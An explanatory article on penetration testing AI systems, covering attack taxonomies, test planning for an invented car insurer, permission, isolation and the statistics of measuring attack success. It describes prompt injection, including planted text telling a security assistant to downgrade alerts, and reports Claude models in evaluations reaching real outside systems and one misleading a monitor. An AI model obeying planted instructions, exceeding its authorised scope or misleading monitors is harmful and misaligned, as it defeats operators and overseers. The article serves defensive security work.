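# Penetration testing of language and vision models for security, trustworthiness and privacy weaknesses

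## What penetration testing means when the target is an AI model

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, made within agreed limits, to show which weaknesses a real attacker could exploit and what the damage would be. Organisations have long commissioned such tests for their networks and software, and now also commission them for systems built around machine-learning models, such as chatbots, coding agents, and cameras that recognise faces or road signs. These systems run on ordinary servers, so ordinary server attacks still work on them. The model adds another kind of weakness, because an attacker can change its output with a sentence in an email or a sticker on a road sign, without breaking into anything.

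### What the models take in and put out

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, y = f(x, θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ is a list of numbers called weights or parameters. A modern language model has billions of weights. The developer sets them by training the model. A program runs examples through it, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The program finds these directions from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Anyone who has the weights can also hold them fixed and compute how the loss would change with each pixel of an image, and so which pixels are worth altering.

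A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

The prompt is the text given to the model. In a finished product, it includes a system prompt in which the operator describes the job and its rules, the user's message, and often documents or web pages that the software has fetched. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as email or a command line, also receives the results of its own actions. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev,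 Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers (150,528 of them for 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each) and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. An object detector also draws a box around each thing it labels. A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and outputs text, so an attacker can also write instructions inside a picture.

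A query means sending the model an input and receiving its output. Some services return only a label or an answer, while others also return the scores or token probabilities behind it, which gives an attacker more information.

### The conventional test and its neighbours

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST published as Special Publication 800-115, gives the standard description of a penetration test. Assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The guide divides the work into four phases. In planning, the parties agree on rules and goals and get management's approval, but do not touch the target. In discovery, testers gather information, scan the target and compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase,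 they try to exploit each candidate vulnerability. A successful exploit often reveals more machines or accounts, so the testers return to discovery with their new access. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends in a document that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends fixes.

A vulnerability scan covers only part of that ground. The scanner compares the software on a machine, and its responses, with signatures of known flaws. It is fast, but Scarfone and colleagues warn of high rates of false alarms, and a match shows only that a flaw may exist. The attack phase of a penetration test confirms whether it does. Scanners also rate flaws one at a time, whereas penetration testers look for minor flaws that can add up to a serious one. Penetration testing requires skilled labour and poses some danger to the systems under test, so Scarfone and colleagues suggest that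 once a year may be enough, with scans in between. A tool that sends a stored set of known hostile prompts to a chatbot is closer to a scan than to a penetration test.

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule for comparing models. Its score is an average over those inputs, whereas an attacker needs only one input that works and can choose it after studying the target.

Red teaming is harder to define. In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a particular adversary with a particular aim, often without the defenders' knowledge, and tests their response as well as their software. In AI, the term is used much more broadly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. Its working definition is structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which would cover nearly everything in this field. *Comparison requires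 valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods have since made it harder to distinguish red teaming from benchmarking as well.

The two communities have also had little contact. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, reviewed 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described a pre-engagement stage, scanning or an attack on the conventional software. Sinha and colleagues argue that the fields should merge because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whichever field it belongs to. Opponents argue that AI differs enough from software to need its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. For a tester, the case for merging seems stronger, since almost every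 deployed model runs inside conventional software.

With all these methods, a failed attack shows much less about the defences than an easy success. An easy success shows that the defences would probably fail against a real attacker of similar skill, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a real state-level attacker may succeed where a realistic simulation of one failed.

### Why unauthorised access is too narrow a criterion

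A conventional tester proves success by gaining access to something that should be off limits, such as an administrator's account, a command line on a server or a copy of a database. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that this criterion misses a class of attacks on AI. In ordinary software, the code fixes the behaviour, so an attacker usually has to seize some resource to change it. A learned model's behaviour depends on its inputs in ways that nobody has written down, and many of those inputs come from outside by design. An attacker can therefore steer the system through a prompt, a document or a camera image without compromising any password or server.

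Attacking a model through an input that its designers opened to the public has a precedent in SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The 2008 guide already lists SQL injection, and Vassilev and colleagues draw the same parallel. The old criterion covers SQL injection because it normally ends in access to data that the attacker had no right to, but an attack that makes an assistant give bad advice may involve no such access.

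Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose a wider criterion, which they call AI-enabled penetration. It is met when an attacker has a realistic way to make the model-driven part of a system behave so that at least one operational objective fails. An operational objective is an outcome the system exists to preserve, such as admitting only authorised people through a door. The tester must also state the threat model under which this holds, which specifies who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. Breaking into a server is still one of several ways to meet the criterion.

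Their worked example is an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up threat reports, recommends a severity level and can start predefined responses, though destructive actions need human approval. Its objective is that no high-severity incident is downgraded, closed or left out of escalation without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker is an outsider who has no credentials and cannot see the system prompt or change the weights, but does control traces of the intrusion, such as file names, email headers and a web page at a domain used in the attack. In one of these, the attacker places text instructing automated systems to treat the related alerts as false positives. If the assistant follows that text instead of only weighing it as evidence, analysts may never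 learn of a real intrusion.

To test this, the testers first write down what counts as failure. They run a known alert without the planted text to confirm that the assistant rates it correctly. Then they add the text and repeat the run many times, recording the model version, settings, retrieved documents, tool calls and final state of the ticket. This example is hypothetical and has no measured success rate.

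A test of this kind can end in five ways. The last column below applies them to the assistant, for illustration.

| Outcome | What the tester has established | How it might look with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible attack route leads to behaviour that violates an objective, often enough to matter | The planted text gets a severe alert downgraded in run after run |
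| Conditional penetration | The same, but only under certain settings, permissions or circumstances | The downgrade happens only where the assistant may edit tickets itself |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The attacker changes the behaviour, but no objective fails | The summary changes, yet the alert reaches an analyst at full severity |
| Non-security model failure | The system behaves wrongly, with no feasible attack route | The assistant downgrades an alert although nobody planted anything |
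| No observed penetration | None of the tested scenarios worked under the stated assumptions | The alert keeps its rating in every run |

This is a proposal by three authors, and no standards body has adopted it. Its chief merit is the fourth row, which keeps a tester from presenting every wrong answer as a successful attack. Whether bias and false answers belong in a penetration test at all remains in dispute. The definition's weakness is that it depends heavily on the client's list of objectives. If the client forgets to list an objective, the test will produce no finding about it, while an objective as broad as "the assistant must always be helpful" can make any odd output count as a penetration. The definition also doesn't fix how often an attack must work, which instead depends on the severity of the consequence.

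Elsewhere, the term is used inconsistently, sometimes within a single document. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes an online guide called the AI Exchange. The introduction to its *AI security testing* page uses "pentesting" to mean conventional security testing and puts simulated attacks on the model under a separate heading. Further down, the page uses "penetration testing" for work on agents, including attempts to hijack the model's goals and to tamper with messages between agents. It also uses the term for testing systems that fetch documents for a model to draw on, from the intake of files to the final answer. A buyer who orders "a penetration test" of a chatbot could therefore receive a careful examination of its web server that includes no hostile prompts, so the scope has to name the model explicitly.

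### NIST's classification of attacks

Testers also need a common vocabulary for attacks, and the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the most systematic one from a standards agency. It separates predictive AI, such as classifiers and detectors, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other media. The distinction depends more on the task than the architecture, so a language model counts as predictive AI when it sorts reviews into positive and negative.

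Within each branch, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack keeps other people from using the system, for instance with inputs that take so much computation that everyone else has to wait. An integrity attack makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, which here includes the model's own weights. Generative systems have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs. The familiar example is a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

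Attacks also differ in the capabilities they require. The taxonomy lists six for predictive systems. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add samples to the training data but cannot choose their labels. For generative systems the taxonomy lists four: control of training data, query access, control of the model, and "resource control", the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will later take in. The outsider in the security-operations example has only resource control.

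From goals and capabilities follow the main classes:

- For predictive systems these are evasion (altering an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output), poisoning (tampering with training data or parameters) and privacy attacks.
- For generative systems they are supply-chain attacks through poisoned data or models, direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the user, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the system will fetch.

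The last dimension is how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can send queries and see the outputs, but has little or no other information. Gray-box covers cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. The practical difference is largely whether the attacker can use the weights to compute gradients, which show which change to an input helps most. Without the weights, the attacker has to search by trial and error or practise on a similar model. White-box access is a strong assumption when a company keeps its weights secret, but Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a test against the worst case. It is the ordinary situation when anyone can download the weights. A black-box attacker who copies enough of a model through queries can also go on to attack it with nearly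 white-box knowledge.

No widely used machine-learning algorithm has an information-theoretic proof of security, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Attempted attacks are therefore the main evidence of how well a defence works.

### Security, privacy and trustworthiness weaknesses

A security weakness lets an attacker disrupt a system or use it for their own ends. For example, a language model may follow instructions hidden in a web page, so that an agent asked to summarise the page sends a file to a stranger. In a well-known vision example, a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after someone alters the sign's appearance.

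A privacy weakness exposes information the system should withhold. A language model given the opening words of a passage about a real person sometimes completes it with an email address or telephone number from its training data. The usual example for an image classifier is membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a classifier only on scans of patients with one disease, learning that a person's scan was among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

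Trustworthiness is the broadest of the three terms and, in NIST's usage, includes the other two. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system works correctly and reliably, is safe for people and property, withstands attacks and mishaps, protects privacy and keeps harmful bias in check. People can also understand how it reaches its outputs, and those responsible for it are open about it and accountable for it. When testers speak of a trustworthiness weakness as something separate, they generally mean a failure of reliability or fairness, such as a language model inventing a court ruling or a face-recognition system making more mistakes with one ethnic group than with another. Both can happen without an attacker, although an attacker may be able to provoke them. The list may change, because NIST is revising the framework it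 comes from, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In July 2025 the White House instructed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

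## Planning a test: objectives, access, permission and isolation

Before testing begins, the tester and the client agree in writing on what the system must never do, which attacker the test imitates, which machines it may access and when it stops. OWASP's AI Exchange divides testing into eight steps: define objectives and scope, understand the system, identify threats, develop attack scenarios, run them, assess the risk, reduce it, and retest after the fixes. The first four are planning, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe in more detail, in a procedure that combines easily with OWASP's. They start from the system's purpose, then identify the behaviour that serves it, the ways an attacker can influence that behaviour, and the results that would count as failure.

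### An invented insurer and its attackers

A hypothetical car insurer uses two models to settle claims. A vision model grades the damage in a claimant's photos as light, moderate or severe. The insurer trained this model on photographs from past claims and runs it on its own servers. A language-model assistant then reads the claim letter and any attachments, looks up the policy and the damage grade, and decides what to do. It can approve payments of up to €1,000 by itself and passes larger claims to a human adjuster. The insurer rents the language model from an outside provider, which keeps the weights on its own servers and answers queries over the internet.

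The main attacker in the threat model is a customer with a genuine policy who wants either a larger payout than the damage warrants or information about other customers. This person can send photos, letters and attachments, and can alter the car before photographing it. They see the decision and the payout, but not the damage grade, the system prompt or the weights of either model. They can file only a few claims before attracting suspicion.

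The threat model also includes a dishonest garage. Every few months, the insurer retrains the vision model on photos and repair invoices that partner garages upload, so a garage controls a small part of the training data. The threat model excludes the insurer's own staff and anyone who has already broken into the provider's servers.

### From a vague aim to a test plan

Clients tend to arrive with aims such as "the assistant should be trustworthy". Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject these because no result of a test could contradict them. The insurer's wish to "resist fraud and protect privacy" might become three objectives:

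1. The assistant approves a payment only when a valid policy covers the claim, and a human adjuster approves anything above €1,000 per accident.
2. Altering a photo, or the look of the car, never earns a higher damage grade than the same damage would otherwise receive.
3. Nobody outside the insurer can obtain personal data about another customer through either model.

The wording matters because, without "per accident", a claimant could split a €3,000 repair into three small claims and the testers would have nothing to report. An objective can be a threshold instead of an absolute rule. The insurer may tolerate an occasional wrong grade but no payment above the limit without an adjuster. The choice between a threshold and an absolute rule affects how many trials the testers need.

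Next, the testers trace how each model's output leads to a result. The assistant reads the damage grade, decides whether to pay, and calls a payment tool, which transfers the money. Tracing these steps shows that a claimant who fools the vision model may get paid without also fooling the language model. It also shows where a later check might neutralise a bad output, and where a small error might grow because other software relies on it.

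The testers then list everything an attacker can reach. For agents, OWASP recommends listing every tool, data source and outside input, including retrieved documents and tool results. The claim letter is a direct route to the assistant, and a garage invoice that it looks up afterwards is an indirect one. Each route has to match the attacker's stated abilities, so the testers exclude changes to the vision model's weights, which would alter its grades but which a claimant cannot make.

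Finally, the plan states which observable results count as failure. For the insurer, it might look like this:

| Objective | Behaviour that serves it | What the attacker can reach | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid payments only | Reading the letter, looking up the policy, calling the payment tool | Letters, attachments, garage invoices | The payment tool receives an approval for an invalid claim, or for more than €1,000 without an adjuster |
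| Grades follow the damage | Grading by the vision model | Photos, the car's surface, photos that garages supply for training | An altered photo gets a higher grade than an unaltered photo of the same damage |
| No leaks about other customers | Document lookup, replies to claimants | Letters, follow-up questions, the decisions themselves | An outsider learns something about another customer from a reply or a decision |

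The parties need to agree in advance how to judge some cases, because once the results are in, the client has a motive to call every finding acceptable. For example, an attack might trigger an approval, only for an alarm to sound and a clerk to stop the payment ten minutes later. OWASP lets testers take such a response into account, and the client may then accept the risk. It also recommends setting aside attacks whose success the client would tolerate, such as getting the claims assistant to write a poem, but keeping a record of them in case the client's tolerance changes.

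The testers then combine these pieces into a scenario, which specifies the attacker's abilities, the system's starting state, the manipulation and the expected effect. As in the security-operations example, they first run the system without an attack, here by submitting an honest claim for €1,500 that should reach an adjuster. If the assistant pays it without referring it to the adjuster, the payment limit is already broken, and a later payment above the limit would not show that the attack worked.

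### A catalogue of tests to choose from

Testers also work from a catalogue, because a client may forget an objective. OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its *AI Testing Guide*, which is separate from the AI Exchange, on 26 November 2025. Marco Morana and Matteo Meucci wrote the first draft that spring, and volunteers expanded it. OWASP describes the guide as the first open, community-driven standard for testing the trustworthiness of AI systems, and intends it for developers, auditors and risk officers as well as security testers.

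The guide sorts its tests into four layers. The application layer covers what users and connected software see, and the model layer covers the trained model itself. The infrastructure layer deals with the supply chain, computing resources and plug-ins around the model, and the data layer with the information used to train and run it. The repository in which OWASP keeps the guide lists 32 tests:

| Layer | Tests | Subjects |
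|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, leaks of users' inputs, unsafe outputs, limits on agents, disclosure of the system prompt, manipulation of embeddings (the numerical codes used to search documents), model extraction, bias, false answers, toxic output, over-reliance by users, explainability |
| Model | 7 | Evasion, poisoning of a running model, poisoned training sets, membership inference, inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs), robustness to new data, goal alignment |
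| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion, plug-in boundaries, misuse of capabilities, poisoning during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), theft of the model during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, removal of data from a running system, diversity of the dataset, harmful content in the data, data minimisation and consent |

mastepanoski advertises a higher figure of 44 test cases in *owasp-ai-testing*, a third-party set of instructions that lets AI agents apply the guide. That figure does not match the repository.

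The layers work better as a checklist than as a way to divide labour. The application layer covers copying a model through queries, the infrastructure layer covers stealing it during development, and the model and data layers both cover attacks that reveal training data. A team that tested one layer at a time could easily repeat some of this work. Several entries also fall outside a penetration test as Allahbakhsh and colleagues define it, because they involve no attacker. For example, checking whether customers consented to the use of their photos is a worthwhile audit.

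The insurer would probably choose about a dozen of the 32, starting with both kinds of prompt injection, limits on agents, evasion, poisoned training sets and membership inference. For agents and systems that retrieve documents, OWASP recommends setting the minimum coverage in advance: which parts the team will test, how deeply, and with how many inputs. The report should then list what the team left untested, and OWASP counts those gaps as findings.

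### How much access and how much effort

The insurer owns the vision model, so it can give the testers the weights for a white-box test. It cannot give them the language model's weights, but they can still see the system prompt, the list of tools and the logs, so their access to the assistant is gray-box.

All of this exceeds what a claimant has, and a client may object that the attacks are unrealistic. Testers usually answer that they have only a week or two, whereas a fraudster may have years and can learn from other fraudsters. A sensible compromise is to search with full access and then try to reproduce each success with only a claimant's access. The report can then separate attacks that a claimant could mount today from those that would first require stolen weights.

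Access also includes where testers enter the system. OWASP recommends attacking through the interface real users have, so that the attacks pass through the production filters, and using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. Attacking the rented language model directly would test the provider's product but not the insurer's own defences. It could also exaggerate the danger if a filter in front of the model would have stopped the attack.

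The effort limit sets the hours, queries, money and tools that the testers may use. It matters most when they find nothing, because the insurer learns very little from "no invalid payment" unless the testers also report their effort, such as "2,000 submissions over ten working days". OWASP argues that tools for varying a failed attack are so common that resistance to simple variations deters only attackers who make no effort. The limit should therefore rise with the potential harm, and the insurer has reason to spend more on testing the payment tool than on testing for rude replies. The budget also has to cover people who understand machine learning and people who know how to attack software, since OWASP advises that teams testing agents need both.

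### Whose permission the tester needs

The insurer can authorise attacks on its own servers, prompts and data, but not on the provider's computers, even with a paid account. The provider's terms of use may forbid customers to get around the model's safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test attempts. The testers need the provider's consent for anything its terms do not already allow, and may also need consent from the cloud company that hosts the claims software. A useful permission letter lists the accounts, dates and types of attack, and includes a telephone number that either side can call to stop the test.

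Some providers grant wider access to testers they have vetted. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes a programme that gives approved security professionals Anthropic's strongest models with fewer safeguards. This approval does not authorise testers to test anyone else's systems.

A tester who works without permission risks prosecution or a lawsuit, as well as a closed account. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 both make unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing, and it does not bind prosecutors in other countries. The policy covers research into security flaws, so it is less clear whether it protects someone who tests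 a chatbot for bias or invented facts.

A safe harbour is a company's public promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that AI developers should offer both a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue good-faith researchers, and a technical one, promising not to suspend their accounts for testing. The technical promise matters because automated abuse detection can mistake a tester for an attacker and end the work without any lawsuit. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so the insurer's provider could not make one on behalf of a cloud host.

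Permission can be contested even where a company invites testing. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral worked under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which allows outsiders to test its systems and report what they find. The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

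The two companies disagree about conduct as well as severity. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post and concluded that the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. Stamos may well be right even if Cathedral did break the rules.

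Better paperwork might have prevented much of this. Nobody has publicly named the suppliers of the affected software, and Anthropic's invitation could cover their systems only as far as its contracts with them allowed. A scope document listing the suppliers would have settled whether the agents were allowed to test those systems. The figure of 12 hours also depends on when counting starts. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, relays Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the suppliers. A shared effort log would have recorded those days.

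### Keeping the test away from real systems

A test can also exceed its limits by accident. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models being tested for hacking ability gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. One partner company had built all the exercises, each of which gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of text to retrieve from that machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

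Other protections were missing too. None of the instructions listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could search. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in tests of this kind. Once the network barrier failed, little else could keep the models from reaching outside systems. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

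The fault took a long time to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed the first three incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some of the affected runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an alarm on unexpected outgoing traffic would probably have exposed the open connection during the first one.

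Anthropic's follow-up experiments, which replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, suggest that a written scope can help but is not enough on its own. One model had assumed that a real company was a permitted target because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, that model went ahead much less often. Another model stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unmistakable, and its stated reasoning misled an automated monitor into treating the environment as a simulation. A planner should therefore write the scope into the instructions but rely on network controls to enforce it.

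Some tests need the internet. For these, the network can restrict the model to a list of permitted addresses instead of blocking the internet completely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without these safeguards.

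The insurer's assistant can move money and send letters, so its testers would work on a copy that has the same prompts, model version and permissions as the production system but contains invented customers. In this copy, the payment tool writes to a dummy ledger and all letters go to a mailbox that the testers own. The network allows outgoing connections only to the language-model provider, and the testers confirm this before they begin by trying to reach another address. The provider's other customers still share its servers, so the testers need the provider's explicit agreement for any test that tries to exhaust computing resources, or they have to drop it.

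### When the law requires a test

Most of these tests are voluntary, but a few laws require something close to them. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must address threats that include poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not use the term "penetration test", but a developer would struggle to show that its defences work without attacking them. Article 55 more explicitly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing.

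Article 15 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, by more than a year for many uses, so planners need to check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

Article 15 may not apply to the invented insurer, because the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not handling car claims. If the insurer operates in the EU, it is more likely to fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. That law requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, and lists penetration testing among the methods. It was not written with language models in mind, so an insurer might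 commission a thorough test of its network every year without ever testing how its claims assistant responds to a hostile letter.

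## Measuring success when the model's answers vary

The insurer's testers write a claim letter meant to make the assistant pay €3,000 without consulting an adjuster. The assistant correctly refers the claim to an adjuster on the first run but pays it on the second, even though the letter is identical. Because the output is partly random, the testers need many runs to estimate the probability that the letter succeeds.

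A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full compliance) on different runs. Even at temperature 0, the verdicts varied for about 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the graphics processors and inconsistent grading.

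Average rates can hide this. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise run by government AI institutes, in which South Korean testers varied an agent's temperature from 0 to 1 and saw no significant change in its overall pass rate. The two results are compatible, because a higher temperature can make some requests more likely to succeed and others less likely. An experiment in *Comparison requires valid measurement* found this pattern in two Llama 2 models. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with temperature.

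A success rate therefore applies only to the configuration tested. The testers should record the exact model version, the temperature, the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, the retrieved documents, and any filters before or after the model. The insurer rents its language model, so the provider might replace it during the test. Rerunning a few reference letters every day would help to detect a replacement. The testers should also start each run with a fresh conversation and a reset ledger, because one attempt could otherwise influence the next. The vision model normally returns the same grade for the same file, but photos of the same car differ in light and angle, so the testers also have to repeat each vision test with different photos of the car.

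### Intervals and repeated attempts

Suppose the letter works in 14 of 200 runs, or 7%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 4% to 11%. If the testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when successes are rare, and with no successes it gives an interval of zero width.

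Suppose instead that the letter fails in 300 independent runs. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate near 1% remains possible. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a success rule out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs. Failed runs can't prove that the assistant never pays above its limit, however many there are, though a single confirmed payment above the limit would disprove it.

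Low success rates still matter when attackers can retry. An attack with success probability p succeeds at least once in k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A claimant who can risk only five claims with the 7% letter has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer should probably worry more about a hundred claimants who share the letter and file once each.

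### Why one prompt is not enough

Running one letter more times gives a better estimate of that letter's success rate, but reveals little about the next letter, because attacks can differ greatly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with planted instructions for five malicious tasks, such as emailing out a login code. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded almost every time. Some attacks must therefore have failed on nearly every attempt, while others worked within the first few.

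The same problem can make the insurer's interval misleading. Suppose the 200 runs were 20 runs each of ten letters, and all 14 successes came from one letter. The testers know that this letter works about 70% of the time, but they have tried only ten letters. Statisticians adjust for this clustering by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per letter and ρ measures how alike the results for one letter are. Here ρ is about 0.68, so the 200 runs give about as much information about letters in general as 14 runs, each of a different letter. The interval widens from 4–11% to roughly 1–31%. A better plan is to run many different letters a few times each, then run the promising ones more often.

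Those repeats have to be fresh runs, because if testers try 50 letters and report the best result, luck will have inflated that result. CAISI avoided a related mistake by developing its attacks on some of the agent's tasks and measuring them on others.

### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

To check whether an attack met the payment objective, the testers can read the dummy ledger. OWASP recommends checking such downstream effects directly, since this usually works better than scanning the model's text. Pattern matching is also reliable when success means printing a known string. The testers can give an invented customer a unique telephone number and search the replies for it, though they would miss a number spelled out in words. Pattern matching works badly when success depends on meaning. For example, a rule that counts every reply without "I'm sorry" as a success will also count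 gibberish.

People can judge meaning, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, some annotators reached different verdicts on the same record of an agent's actions. The tasks were sometimes ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Written criteria help, as does having two people label each case independently before discussing their disagreements.

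Testers with thousands of replies to grade usually turn to another language model. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Testers estimate both by comparing its verdicts with human labels, and can then correct the observed rate:

true rate ≈ (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

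If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports a 12% success rate, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.85, or about 8%. In 1,000 runs, the grader would catch about 74 of 82 real successes but also flag about 46 of the 918 failures as successes, so more than a third of the reported successes would be false.

The correction adds its own uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for the limited number of both human labels and runs. Suppose the 12% came from 24 successes in 200 runs, and the testers checked the grader against 100 human-labelled successes and 100 human-labelled failures. The interval is then about 0.4% to 15%. When real successes are rare, labelling more failures narrows the interval most, because nearly all the uncertainty about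 the grader comes from its false alarms.

The formula also depends on measuring the grader's errors on outputs from the model being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that reusing one set of error rates for several models can create false differences between them. For example, suppose a second model has the same true rate of 8%, but the grader's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 on its outputs. The grader would flag about 16% of that model's runs, and correcting with the old error rates would give 13% instead of 8%. The distortion grows as the grader gets worse, because the formula's denominator approaches zero.

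### How reliable model graders are

Recent studies suggest that a specificity of 0.95 may be optimistic for difficult material. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three grader models with human labels on 279 conversations in which one AI model attacked another. The graders' F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct, were 86%, 66% and 62%. A team that chose its grader without checking it against human labels could easily have picked one of the weaker two.

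Grading agents seems harder than grading chat. Across nine languages, Seah and colleagues found that one grader model's verdicts differed from human verdicts on 15% to 36% of tasks, and another's on 23% to 41%. The models' verdicts were usually more lenient than the human ones. For instance, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted the partial compliance as a failure, while some grader models passed it because the agent had not finished.

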